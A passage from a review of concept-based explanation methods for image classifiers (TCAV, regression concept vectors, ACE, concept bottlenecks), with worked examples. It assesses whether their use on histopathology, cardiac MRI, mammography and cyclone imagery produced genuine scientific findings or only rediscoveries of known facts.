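# Concept explanations of image models: their use for scientific findings and for building in prior knowledge

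## What a concept explanation measures, and what would count as a discovery

A concept explanation estimates how much an image model's output depends on a property of images that a person can recognise and usually name, such as stripes, a haemorrhage or the eye of a cyclone. Machine-learning researchers developed these explanations in the late 2010s, mostly to check what a classifier relies on. Some researchers have since claimed that concept explanations might also reveal new scientific findings from what a model has learned, and let people build their own knowledge of a task into a model.

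An image classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one score per class, such as zebra and fire engine, or tumour and healthy tissue. Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are made up of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the previous layer. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called the image's activations at that layer. There can be many thousands of them, and individual activations seldom correspond to anything a person would name. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) shows a single network unit that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees.

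Before concept explanations, the usual tool was the saliency map, which marks each pixel of an image by how strongly the class score would change if that pixel changed. A saliency map shows where the score is sensitive, but not what matters about that spot. *Mask of Truth*, a study that masked parts of chest X-rays and eye photographs before classifying them, points out that a network for eye photographs could focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there.

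### From example images to a TCAV score

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method that starts from a concept instead of pixels. It works on a trained network without retraining it. The user picks a concept $C$ and collects a set $P_C$ of images that show it and a set $N$ of random images. The concept doesn't have to be one of the network's classes, and the images don't have to come from its training data. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine.

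The user runs both sets through the network and records the activations $f_l(x)$ of every image $x$ at a chosen layer $l$. The user then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a line if the layer has two activations per image, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane if it has more. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v_C^l$, is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary that points to the concept's side.

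The sensitivity score measures what happens to a class score when one image's activations move a tiny step along the CAV. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the function by which the rest of the network turns the activations at layer $l$ into the score for class $k$. Then

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l .$$

The gradient $\nabla h_{l,k}$ lists the rates at which the class score changes with each activation. Multiplying each entry by the matching entry of the CAV and adding the products gives the rate at which the score changes in the concept's direction. A positive value means a little more of the concept would raise the class score for this image.

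The TCAV score collects these values over all the images $X_k$ that carry the label $k$, and is simply the share of them with a positive sensitivity score:

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l}=\frac{\text{number of images in } X_k \text{ with a positive } S_{C,k,l}}{\text{number of images in } X_k}.$$

For example, suppose that the layer has only two activations and that the concept is "striped". Two striped images have the activations $(8,3)$ and $(5,7)$, and two random images have $(4,0)$ and $(1,4)$. These four points are the corners of a square, so the boundary runs halfway between the striped pair and the random pair. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is $(4,3)$, and scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV, $(0.8, 0.6)$.

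Now take three zebra photographs, and suppose that the gradients of the zebra score at their activations are $(2,1)$, $(-1,3)$ and $(1,-2)$. The sensitivity scores are

- $0.8\cdot 2+0.6\cdot 1=2.2$
- $0.8\cdot(-1)+0.6\cdot 3=1.0$
- $0.8\cdot 1+0.6\cdot(-2)=-0.4$

Two of the three are positive, so the TCAV score is $2/3$. It would still be $2/3$ if the last value were $-40$, because only the signs count. (Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could keep the magnitudes.) A TCAV score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the concept accounts for 90% of the prediction, or even that it has a larger effect than a concept with a score of 0.7.

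Any set of images yields a CAV, even if the images have nothing in common. To guard against meaningless CAVs, Kim and colleagues retrain the CAV against fresh random images, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the resulting TCAV scores differ from 0.5. They compare against 0.5 because reversing a CAV flips its score around that value, as from $2/3$ to $1/3$ in the example, so the scores of meaningless directions should scatter evenly around it. For zebras, the test rejected a "dotted" concept that had scored high at one layer.

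Kim and colleagues also tested the scores in a setting where they could check what the network relied on. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, then trained four networks, each with a different share of the correct captions replaced by random words. A network could learn to use the object, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions roughly indicated which it used. For cabs, this accuracy and the TCAV score for the object both stayed high at every level of caption noise. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. When 50 people used saliency maps to judge which concept mattered more, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are decent evidence that TCAV can rank two concepts. But the experimenters had built both concepts into the pictures themselves, which a scientist hoping to learn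 something new can rarely do.

Concepts that occur together cause trouble even for a claim about the model alone. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe a model that depends on nothing but an animal's colour, with data in which 90% of the cats are white and 90% of the dogs are black. A CAV trained on cats would then point in nearly the same direction as one trained on white animals, and TCAV could mark "cat" as important to a model that makes no use of it. The remedy they discuss is the causal concept effect, which compares the model's average output on images with the concept switched on and switched off:

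$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}[f(x\mid do(C=1))]-\mathbb{E}[f(x\mid do(C=0))].$$

The notation $do$ means setting the concept and leaving everything else unchanged. This requires either an environment in which one can do so or a generative model that can produce the altered images. For most medical concepts, neither is easy to obtain.

### Concepts without labels, and concepts built into the model

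TCAV can only score concepts that a person thought of and collected images for. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) argued that this severely limits what the method can discover, and proposed an algorithm named ACE to avoid this limit. ACE cuts the images of one class into segments at three resolutions to catch textures, parts and whole objects. It passes each segment through the network, groups segments with similar activations, drops the outliers, and computes a TCAV score for each group as if a person had supplied it. They ran ACE on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. People who saw five segments from one group and one intruder spotted the intruder 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts labelled by humans. Participants agreed less on what to call the groups, with an average of 56% using the most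 common word or a synonym of it.

Clustering puts each segment into one group. Dictionary learning is looser, and writes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set,

$$f_l(x)\approx \sum_i s_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

with most of the weights $s_i(x)$ equal to zero. Each direction $d_i$ is then a possible concept, and a person looks at the images with the largest weights to work out what it might stand for. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained on another model's activations, are one way to learn the directions. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, treat clustering and the various ways of factorising a matrix of activations as one family. They also state the price of doing without labels: some of the concepts may make no sense to anybody, and attaching names to the rest remains manual work.

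The other route is to build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts from the image and then predicts the label from that list, so a user can both read the concepts and change them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compares this with training linear classifiers on the activations of an ordinary network that has already been trained. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck's concept predictions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true values, compared with 0.72 for those read from an ordinary network. The paper also argues that even when a direction in the activations predicts a concept well, it is unclear how to alter the activations so that only that concept changes. Bottleneck models can suffer from what Lee and colleagues call concept leakage, where the numbers meant to represent the named concepts also carry other information that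 helps predict the label, so the weight on "bone spur" may partly reflect something else.

### The two claims and where they come from

Both larger claims appear in one sentence near the start of *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* (Piratla, Heo and colleagues, 2023), which says that concept explanations "show promise for encoding task-specific prior knowledge" and for "propelling scientific discovery". It cites *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) for prior knowledge and the chapter by Yeh and colleagues for discovery. The sentence serves as motivation for the paper, which is about how noisy the explanations are and a way to estimate them that accounts for the noise.

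Yeh and colleagues' evidence for discovery is a paragraph listing five applications. Four use images (lymph nodes, hearts, calcifications and tropical cyclones) and one uses hospital records over time. For each, they name concepts that were relevant to a model's predictions, but they don't say that any of these concepts was new to the field. Among the open questions at the end of the chapter, they ask whether concepts could transfer knowledge to humans from a model that outperforms them. Kim and colleagues had closed with a similar hope. The chapter is therefore better evidence that people have used concept explanations in science than that these explanations have produced scientific findings.

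The claim about prior knowledge is that knowledge can also pass in the opposite direction, from people to the model. In Yuksekgonul and colleagues' design, a domain expert can choose the concepts and edit the weights that connect them to labels when a weight looks wrong. We can test whether this improves a model by measuring its accuracy, so this claim is much easier to test than the one about discovery.

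The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), on the use of AI in science, expresses similar hopes. It gives three purposes for explanations: to confirm existing knowledge, to discover new knowledge and to shape how a model behaves. It also warns that the same workflow can create false knowledge.

### From the model to the world

"The model's output depends on X" is a claim about software, and it can be true even when X does not go with the disease in patients. When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they inspected. The result is a correct and useful description of the network, but all it shows about the world is what sports photographers tend to include in their pictures.

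Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish between auditing a model and learning from it. An auditor checks the model against what is already known, while a scientist who wants to learn from the model has to trust it on questions nobody has answered. To draw conclusions about the world from the model, the scientist needs at least accurate predictions on new data, a stable estimate of the concept's importance, and no confounder (a factor that influences both the image and the label) that explains the link between the concept and the label.

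The first two correspond to two errors that Freiesleben and colleagues define. Let $m$ be the best possible predictor, $\hat m$ the trained model, $g$ the calculation that extracts an answer from a predictor, and $\hat g$ the estimate of that calculation from a finite set of images. With $d$ for the distance between two answers,

$$\text{model error}=d\big(g(m),g(\hat m)\big),\qquad \text{estimation error}=d\big(g(\hat m),\hat g(\hat m)\big).$$

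In their worked example, a network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades, most of the uncertainty seemed to come from the model error. This matters for TCAV because the 500 repetitions vary the random images but not the network. They can be used to assess the estimation error, but not whether a second network, trained on the same task and equally accurate, would give the same answer.

Freiesleben and colleagues also require that the best possible predictor could answer the question, given some knowledge of how the data are distributed. TCAV scores fit this requirement poorly, because two networks can give identical outputs for every image but compute different activations, and their scores for the same concept can then differ. A TCAV score therefore depends partly on how a particular network arranges its activations.

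The condition that confounders be ruled out is perhaps the one that fails most often in medicine. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks to detect COVID-19 on chest radiographs. The networks did well on held-out images, but saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the image edges and on laterality markers, the letters that distinguish left from right. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output much more than swapping random patches of the same size, so the explanation was right about the model. But the positive and negative images came from different sources, and the markers revealed the source. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half of their performance.

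*SHORTKIT-ML*, which presents software for detecting such shortcuts, mentions a dataset in which the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip-fracture labels, and chest drains that serve as a proxy for a collapsed lung. A drain is not strictly a confounder, since doctors insert it to treat the collapsed lung, but it should not be reported as a new sign of the disease either. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays, with moderate accuracy, which patients avoid refried beans. The network probably used traces in the image of some third factor, such as the clinic or the patient's sex, that is also correlated with diet.

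Testing at new hospitals exposed the laterality markers, but it will not expose every such feature. Oh and Jin discuss how patients are positioned for the X-ray, which in the same study kept a consistent relation to the diagnosis in both datasets. If a feature accompanies the disease in every testable population, a model that uses the feature and a model that uses the disease make the same predictions, and more validation of this kind cannot distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires altering the image so that the pathology changes while the posture stays the same, or finding a ward that positions every patient alike.

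An accurate model can depend on a concept that does not correlate with the outcome. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives the example of a loan-default model in which age appears important although it does not predict default. The model uses age to correct other variables, which do predict default but also vary with age. An image network could use the brightness of a scan in the same way, and a concept explanation would correctly list brightness as important.

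Oh and Jin go further, arguing that even a perfectly accurate model with a perfectly correct explanation would not justify a claim about how a phenomenon works, because accuracy concerns only outcomes and the explanation describes only the model. Two models can predict every outcome correctly and still work differently inside. This seems right as an argument against inferring mechanisms from a network. It is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that X is associated with the disease, because anyone who can measure X can check that claim without the model.

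### Rediscovery, candidate finding, validated finding

A *rediscovery* is the recovery of something experts already knew. It is evidence about the method, but little evidence if the method could not have failed. For example, a researcher might test whether a classifier uses six signs from a textbook and report that all six matter. This result shows little unless some irrelevant concepts were tested in the same way and scored low.

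A *candidate finding* is a relation that an explanation suggests, that nobody had established before, and that nobody has yet tested independently of the model. The concept may be familiar even if its link to the disease is new. With clusters or dictionary directions, the concept itself may also be new, and someone must then describe it well enough for others to recognise it. Oh and Jin would require a little more. On their account, a description of a model becomes a hypothesis about the world only with some outside support: a fit with existing theory, agreement with systems whose workings are known, or at least a way to test it.

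A *validated finding* is a candidate finding that someone has confirmed on new data, or by a measurement that does not rely on the model that suggested it. If a network seems to use the spacing between cells, a pathologist can measure the spacing on slides from other patients and check whether it is associated with the outcome. Computing the TCAV score again on a second batch of slides would not validate the finding, because the score would still depend on the same network. The pathologist's measurements can show an association, but Freiesleben and colleagues stress that such inferences cannot establish more without additional assumptions. A validated finding can still be due to a confounder. For example, patient positioning might well predict the outcome in two datasets and fail only in a ward where all patients lie in the same position.

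## Lymph nodes, hearts, mammograms and cyclones: the first examples cited

Yeh and colleagues describe each of the four image studies on their list in one sentence, with no sample size or score. The studies date from 2018 and 2019, when TCAV was still new, and all four aimed mainly to demonstrate a method. Judging each result requires details that the list leaves out.

### Nuclear texture in lymph nodes

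Pathologists grade a breast tumour partly by how far its cell nuclei depart from normal in size, shape and texture. These are matters of degree. To train a CAV for "large nuclei", someone would have to choose a cut-off between large and small, and the CAV would then ignore every difference on either side of it. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, fit the measurement itself instead. Their regression concept vector (RCV) works as follows:

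1. Measure the concept in each of a set of images. For nuclear area, the measurement $c_j$ is the average area of the nuclei in image $x_j$, taken from annotated outlines.
2. Run the images through the network and record the activations $f_l(x_j)$ at a layer.
3. Find the linear function of the activations that best predicts the measurements, $c_j\approx v_C\cdot f_l(x_j)+b$, by least squares. The vector $v_C$ points in the direction in which the predicted area grows fastest, and this is the RCV.
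4. For each test image, compute the sensitivity score along $v_C$, exactly as with a CAV.

They then combine the scores of all the test images into a "bidirectional relevance",

$$Br=R^2\times\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma},$$

where $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the sensitivity scores. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the measurements that the linear fit accounts for, so a concept that the layer barely represents gets a score near zero. Finally, they divide every concept's $Br$ by the largest absolute value on the list.

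Suppose a layer has two activations, and images with the activations $(0,0)$, $(5,0)$, $(0,5)$ and $(5,5)$ have average nuclear areas of 65, 75, 95 and 205 pixels. The best linear fit is $40+12a_1+16a_2$, with $R^2=0.8$, and scaling $(12,16)$ to length 1 gives the RCV $(0.6,0.8)$. If three test images have sensitivity scores of 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and $Br$ is 1.6 before the final division. With scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, the mean and the TCAV score are still 2 and 1, but $Br$ drops to about 0.6.

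Unlike a yes/no CAV, this method needs no cut-off and includes a check that the layer contains the concept at all. The sign of $Br$ also gives the direction of the effect. Graziani and colleagues introduced $Br$ partly because TCAV ignores the size of the sensitivities, but $Br$ only partly solves this. If every sensitivity score were 100 times larger, $Br$ would be the same. Concepts with a small but consistent effect in one direction can therefore score highly. The final division also means that at least one concept on every list scores 1 or −1.

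They took a network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it further to tell tumour from other tissue, using more than 40,000 patches from Camelyon16 and Camelyon17, two collections of lymph node slides from breast cancer patients. It classified 92.4% of patches from unseen patients correctly, compared with 98.7% for a leading classifier of the time. The concept images were 300 patches of breast tissue from a different dataset, which had outlines of the nuclei but no tumour labels. They tested six measurements, chosen to reflect the Nottingham grading system for breast cancer, and repeated each computation 30 times. They then used a t-test with a threshold of 0.01 to compare the TCAV scores with 0.5 and the $Br$ scores with 0.

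*Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) applied a better regression to the same task and the same 300 concept images. The p-values below come from the first paper and the scores from the second, which dropped the last two measurements.

| Measurement of the nuclei | p-value, TCAV | p-value, $Br$ | TCAV score | $Br$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation (how well a pixel predicts its neighbours) | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.01 | −1 |
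| Angular second moment (uniformity of texture) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.53 |
| Contrast (difference between neighbouring pixels) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Area | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Eccentricity (elongation) | 0.02 | 0.30 | – | – |
| Euler number (pieces minus holes) | 0.01 | 1.0 | – | – |

Higher contrast inside the nuclei pushed the network towards "tumour", and a smooth, regular texture pushed it away. The 2018 paper notes that this agrees with the Nottingham system, which treats unusually dark nuclei as a sign of abnormality. The 2020 paper cites a 1957 study of 1,409 breast cancers for the grading criteria, so the result is a rediscovery. Still, the test could have come out differently, since two of the six concepts failed on $Br$ and the others could have had the opposite sign.

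The result for area is odd. Pathologists give larger nuclei a higher grade, but a TCAV score of 0.34 means that larger nuclei lowered the tumour score in about two thirds of the patches. $Br$ is positive, so larger nuclei raised the score on average, presumably because a minority of patches had large positive values. The 2020 discussion doesn't address this. The result might reflect a fact about lymph nodes, a quirk of this network or a poor fit. Anyone with outlined nuclei on labelled lymph node slides could check the first possibility without a network.

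The regression can fit a concept poorly. When each feature contributed one number per position, $R^2$ for the four remaining concepts lay between 0.26 and 0.50, depending on the layer. Pooling each feature over the whole picture, so that it contributed a single number, raised $R^2$ to between 0.60 and 0.70 in the last layer examined. In the first layer, however, correcting for the number of activations cut the $R^2$ for contrast from 0.24 to 0.04. Reassuringly, $R^2$ was zero or below for a fake concept made by assigning random values to images of handwritten digits.

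### Filling and ejection rates in the heart

A CAV doesn't come with a picture, so a user has to trust that it represents the concept it is labelled with. In *Global and Local Interpretability for Cardiac MRI Classification*, Clough, Oksuz and colleagues (2019) found a way to visualize CAVs. Their model contained a variational autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses an image into a short list of numbers (its latent code) and a decoder network rebuilds the image from that list. The input was a sequence of 50 frames covering one heartbeat, each showing the outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle in three slices. The encoder turned each frame into 128 numbers, and a classifier used the 50 codes to predict whether the person had coronary artery disease.

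All the parts share one training objective:

$$L=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[L_{\text{recon}}+\beta L_{\text{KL}}\big]+\gamma L_{\text{class}}.$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions of the $T=50$ frames. The second pulls the codes towards a common centre, so that nearby codes decode to similar hearts. The third penalises wrong diagnoses. Clough and colleagues first trained the autoencoder alone ($\gamma=0$), then everything together ($\gamma=1$).

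The data came from 10,816 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to their medical records, 778 of them had the disease. On 500 test subjects, the classifier reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning a 78% chance of ranking a random patient above a random healthy person. The concepts were five standard measurements of heart function. For each one, Clough and colleagues took 5,000 other participants without the disease, trained a CAV to separate the 1,000 with the highest values from the 1,000 with the lowest, and computed sensitivity scores for the test subjects.

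| Concept | Share of positive sensitivity scores | Mean sensitivity score |
|---|---|---|
| Low peak filling rate | 99.6% | 0.156 |
| Low peak ejection rate | 88.8% | 0.077 |
| Low ejection fraction | 78.2% | 0.042 |
| Uneven thickening of the heart wall | 63.4% | 0.016 |
| Low atrial peak filling rate | 58.2% | 0.005 |

To visualize a concept, they took a real test subject, added or subtracted the CAV, and decoded the result. For "low peak ejection rate", the decoded left ventricle contracted in a visibly different way. This is a useful check on the label, which TCAV alone doesn't offer, but it relies on visual inspection. The paper also doesn't explain how a change along the CAV, which belongs to a 64-unit layer of the classifier, is converted into a change in the 128-number codes that the decoder needs.

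The result is weak as a finding about hearts. Clough and colleagues call the biomarkers well established. All five concepts describe a heart in poor condition, and all five gave positive results. The study included no irrelevant concept, random direction or significance test, so it is hard to say whether 58.2% differs from what a meaningless CAV would give. The network also had little to use besides the heart's shape and motion, because it was trained on outlines, which discard everything visible in the tissue. A version trained on the raw images did slightly better, with an AUC of 0.81, but its reconstructions were too blurred to interpret.

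Ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat, ranked only third, well behind the rate at which the ventricle refills. This ranking is hard to interpret because four of the five measurements come from the same curve of blood volume over time, so their CAVs probably overlap. Age could also explain part of the ranking, because older people are more likely to have coronary artery disease and their hearts fill more slowly. Clough and colleagues mention no matching by age. They also removed people with other serious heart conditions from the healthy group, which makes it harder to tell a sign of coronary artery disease from a sign of any failing heart.

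Later work on heart MRI moved towards concepts not chosen in advance. *Interpretability of a Deep Learning Model in the Application of Cardiac MRI* (2021) applied a version of TCAV with a discovery phase to a network that outlines the parts of the heart. The network was trained on patients with four heart muscle diseases and a healthy group. The paper describes the method as a way to uncover features of disease, but its question was whether the discovered concepts matched the two ventricles and the heart muscle, so known anatomy was again the standard.

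### Calcifications in mammograms

The third study on the list, *UBS* (Yeche, Harrison and Berthier, 2019), concerns radiomic features, which are numbers that software computes from a medical image to describe its intensity, texture and shape. Medical models had often used these features directly, and Yeche and colleagues wanted to know how the features relate to what a neural network learns. According to *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis* (2021), a review of interpretability methods, the researchers used regression concept vectors to find which radiomic features mattered when a network classified calcifications and masses in patches of mammograms.

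Their main contribution was a new score, Unit Ball Surface Sampling, that doesn't depend on the layer. Sensitivities from different layers are hard to compare, partly because a typical direction of length 1 lines up less with a given gradient when a layer has more activations. *Explainable Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Singh, Sengupta and Lakshminarayanan, 2020) describes the score as an improvement on TCAV for continuous concepts with many dimensions.

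Yeh and colleagues write that Yeche's team "discover" that increased entropy and variations of intensity are useful for predicting calcifications. They don't use that verb for any of the other studies, and it seems too strong here. Calcifications are small, bright deposits of calcium on a darker background, so a patch that contains them will usually have more varied intensities than one without them, and entropy measures that variation. The result is roughly a description, in radiomics terms, of what a calcification looks like. It is good evidence that the concept vectors capture something sensible, but a radiologist would learn little from it about breast disease.

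More recent work on mammography is still about the networks. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) reports single neurons that respond selectively to calcifications or breast implants, and compares how training data and fine-tuning change which concepts a network learns. It can also show where clinically important features remain underrepresented, which could help someone build a better network. The paper presents its findings as insights into how networks capture knowledge of mammography.

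### The eye of a cyclone

For the cyclone example, Yeh and colleagues cite a conference talk by Sprague, Wendoloski and Guch (2019), *Interpretable AI for Deep Learning−Based Meteorological Applications*. According to its abstract, the goal was to assess whether a network can learn physically relevant features, not necessarily to build the most accurate model. The numbers appear in slides the same team prepared a few weeks earlier, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Application to Tropical Cyclone CNN* (Wendoloski, Sprague and colleagues, 2018).

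Wendoloski and colleagues' network sorted infrared satellite images into tropical depressions, tropical storms, the five hurricane categories and a no-cyclone class. It had four convolutional layers and about 52 million parameters, and reached about 90% test accuracy. It was trained on about 14,000 images from only 71 storms, or roughly 200 per storm. Wendoloski and colleagues don't say whether the test images came from storms that were absent from the training set. If the two sets shared storms, the test accuracy overstates how well the network would classify new ones, since two images of a hurricane taken an hour apart are nearly the same.

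To get a CAV for "eye", they collected more than 50 images of eyes and compared them with pictures from a library of object photographs. For 87% of a few hundred Category 4 images, moving along this CAV made the correct class more likely. For tropical depressions, which are too weak to have a proper eye, the figure was 29%. In a later poster, *Interpretable AI for Deep-Learning-Based Meteorological Applications*, Wendoloski and Guch give the same two numbers and call the eye "significantly important" to Category 4 predictions. They varied the negative images when computing the CAV but don't report a p-value.

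The main weakness is the choice of negative images. A direction that separates cyclone eyes from photographs of objects could represent the eye, or the large, cold, round mass of cloud that strong hurricanes also have. Images of storms without an eye would have been a much better comparison. The difference between 87% and 29% suggests that the direction is related to a storm's strength, which is a weaker claim than that it represents the eye.

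Meteorologists already knew that Category 4 hurricanes tend to have an eye, which forecasters have long used to estimate intensity from satellite images. Wendoloski and colleagues call the results "obvious for this test case" on their slide and present the model only to demonstrate the methods. Yeh and colleagues list the same result under scientific domains without that caveat.

In the same slides, one way of adding faint noise reduced the network's accuracy to 0.81% on 123 images of Hurricane Michael that it had classified correctly. The presenters noted that the noise seemed to alter the cloud-free parts of the image. So a network can have a high TCAV score for the eye and still depend heavily on parts of the picture that a forecaster would ignore. About a year and a half later, *Evaluation, Tuning and Interpretation of Neural Networks for Meteorological Applications* (2020) still listed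 how best to interpret such networks as one of the field's open questions.

### Agreement with what experts already knew

All four results are rediscoveries, and defenders of this kind of work would say they are meant to be. Wendoloski and colleagues argue that predictions of physical processes should depend on physically relevant features, especially where lives are at stake. Graziani and colleagues (2020) want physicians to be able to verify that a network uses the right prognostic factors, and to catch it if it relies on watermarks or text printed on the images. Rediscoveries also test the method, since it would be foolish to believe what TCAV finds in a disease that nobody understands if it couldn't find the eye in a hurricane.

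This reply seems right but incomplete. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a survey of about 409 brain imaging studies, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) also treat checking a model and extracting new insights from it as two goals of interpretability. Checking a model is worthwhile even if it yields no new insights. But the checks differ in how easily they could have failed. The lymph node study's check is stronger than those in the heart and cyclone studies because it included a significance test, which some concepts failed. The cyclone study had one informative contrast, and the heart study had none.

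Another difficulty is that these checks test the network and the method at the same time. If the eye had scored low, either the network ignored the eye or TCAV failed to detect that the network used it, and we couldn't tell which from the score alone. Kim and colleagues' experiment with captions avoided this problem because they had a separate estimate of what each network relied on. When the only standard is what experts expect, Singh and colleagues warn of observer bias, in which people may favour the explanation that matches their expectations over the one that describes the model correctly.

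In the lymph node study, Graziani and colleagues chose eccentricity as a concept because the grading system includes the shape of nuclei. When eccentricity failed, they concluded in 2020 that it and the Euler number were "not appropriate to the task". They may well be right, since the average elongation of nuclei is a crude measure of irregular shape. But if a match confirms the method and a mismatch only discredits the concept, no result can count against the method.

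Concept lists in medicine still come mostly from existing expertise. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) gives necrosis, tumour borders and dividing cells as typical concepts, and pathologists already recognise all three. It describes a trade-off in which labelling the concepts takes work but gives clinicians explanations they can audit. A list of familiar concepts can still reveal a new link between a structure and an outcome, if experts can't already read that outcome from the image. The first examples mostly did not meet this condition. Pathologists can see tumour in a lymph node, radiologists can see calcifications, and forecasters judge a storm's category partly from satellite pictures. Only the heart study took its label from medical records instead of from a reading of the images, and its concepts were five measurements that cardiologists already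 used.

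## Tumour tissue: breast receptor status, prostate grade and a new pattern in colon cancer

Pathologists can see whether a slide stained with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) contains tumour, but they can't reliably read a breast cancer's receptor status from it. This routine stain colours nuclei purple and most other tissue pink, whatever receptors the cells carry. The receptors are proteins in or on the tumour cells. ER responds to oestrogen, PR to progesterone and HER2 to growth signals, and doctors use all three to choose treatments. To detect them, a laboratory has to stain more tissue with antibodies, separately for each receptor.

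The routine H&E stain gives some hints of receptor status. American guidelines from 2019 recommend checking again when a tumour appears low-grade (its cells still resemble normal ones) but tests negative for ER, because low-grade tumours are rarely ER-negative. A network that predicts receptor status from H&E slides must therefore use links between tissue appearance and receptor status that pathologists know only in part, so explaining the network may reveal new ones.

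### Six concepts for three receptors

In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network for each receptor. To get labels for small regions of tissue, they cut three thin slices from each tissue block, stained each slice with H&E and scanned it. They then washed out the H&E and stained the same slice for one receptor. Pathologists compared the two images and marked areas of invasive tumour as positive or negative. Each network learned to classify patches about a millimetre wide as positive tumour, negative tumour or anything else, and a simpler model combined the patch predictions into one prediction per slide.

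For the TCAV analysis, Gamble and colleagues asked breast pathologists which features had known or likely links to receptor status, and settled on six concepts:

- high-grade carcinoma
- low-grade carcinoma
- invasive lobular carcinoma, whose cells often grow in single lines
- ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), where the tumour cells are still confined to the milk ducts
- desmoplasia, a scar-like reaction in the tissue around a tumour
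- tumour-infiltrating lymphocytes, which are immune cells among the tumour cells

The researchers sampled at least 100 patches per concept from areas that pathologists had marked on 45 slides. As controls, they drew 10 sets of 500 random patches. They trained 20 linear classifiers for each concept and computed TCAV scores on 500 patches known to be positive or negative for each receptor.

| Receptor | AUC, patches | AUC, slides | Concepts linked more to "positive" | Concepts linked more to "negative" |
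|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 0.94 | 0.86 | low grade | lymphocytes |
| PR | 0.94 | 0.75 | low grade, lobular, DCIS, desmoplasia | high grade |
| HER2 | 0.81 | 0.60 | – | low grade, lobular |

The patch AUCs overstate how well the network recognises receptor status, because they measure how well it separates receptor-positive tumour from everything else, including healthy tissue. A network that was good at finding tumour but mediocre at recognising receptors could still score well. The slide AUCs compare only positive with negative cancers, and the HER2 result is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gamble and colleagues suspect that unreliable HER2 labels partly explain this. Whatever the cause, a description of what this network relies on is poor evidence about HER2-positive cancers.

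The ER and PR results agree with what pathologists already knew about grade, lobular tumours and lymphocytes, as Gamble and colleagues note. The results could have contradicted this knowledge, for example by linking low grade to ER-negative predictions. But as in the heart study, the list of concepts included no irrelevant one for comparison.

The random patches cause a problem similar to the one with the object photographs in the cyclone study. Gamble and colleagues drew them from all tissue areas, and about two thirds of the labelled patches in their training data were not invasive tumour, so the CAV for low-grade carcinoma could partly represent tumour in general. But the PR network linked low grade to positive predictions and high grade to negative ones, so the two CAVs cannot both represent only tumour. Training a CAV on low-grade patches against high-grade patches would have isolated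 grade more cleanly.

The associations that might be new came from a different analysis. Gamble and colleagues grouped tumour patches into 25 clusters, using a separate network trained to find similar-looking images. Five pathologists described 10 patches from each cluster without knowing the predicted receptor status. The team then grouped the clusters by that status. Four clusters with a lot of fat had high predictions for ER and PR and low ones for HER2. Clusters with cribriform growth, in which the tumour is full of sieve-like holes, tended to have mixed predictions.

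Gamble and colleagues suggest these links as a starting point for future work, which seems appropriate. The link with fat isn't consistent even within the model, since another mostly fatty cluster had low predictions for all three receptors.

One cluster shows how a candidate finding of this kind can be wrong. It contained tumour with pools of mucus, which the networks mostly predicted to be negative for ER and PR, but earlier studies had found that such tumours are mostly positive. Gamble and colleagues think the networks may have had too few examples, and that the antibody stain may vary in mucous areas. Without those earlier studies, the cluster would have looked about as promising as the fatty ones, because it also had a distinctive appearance and a consistent prediction.

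### Regions instead of directions

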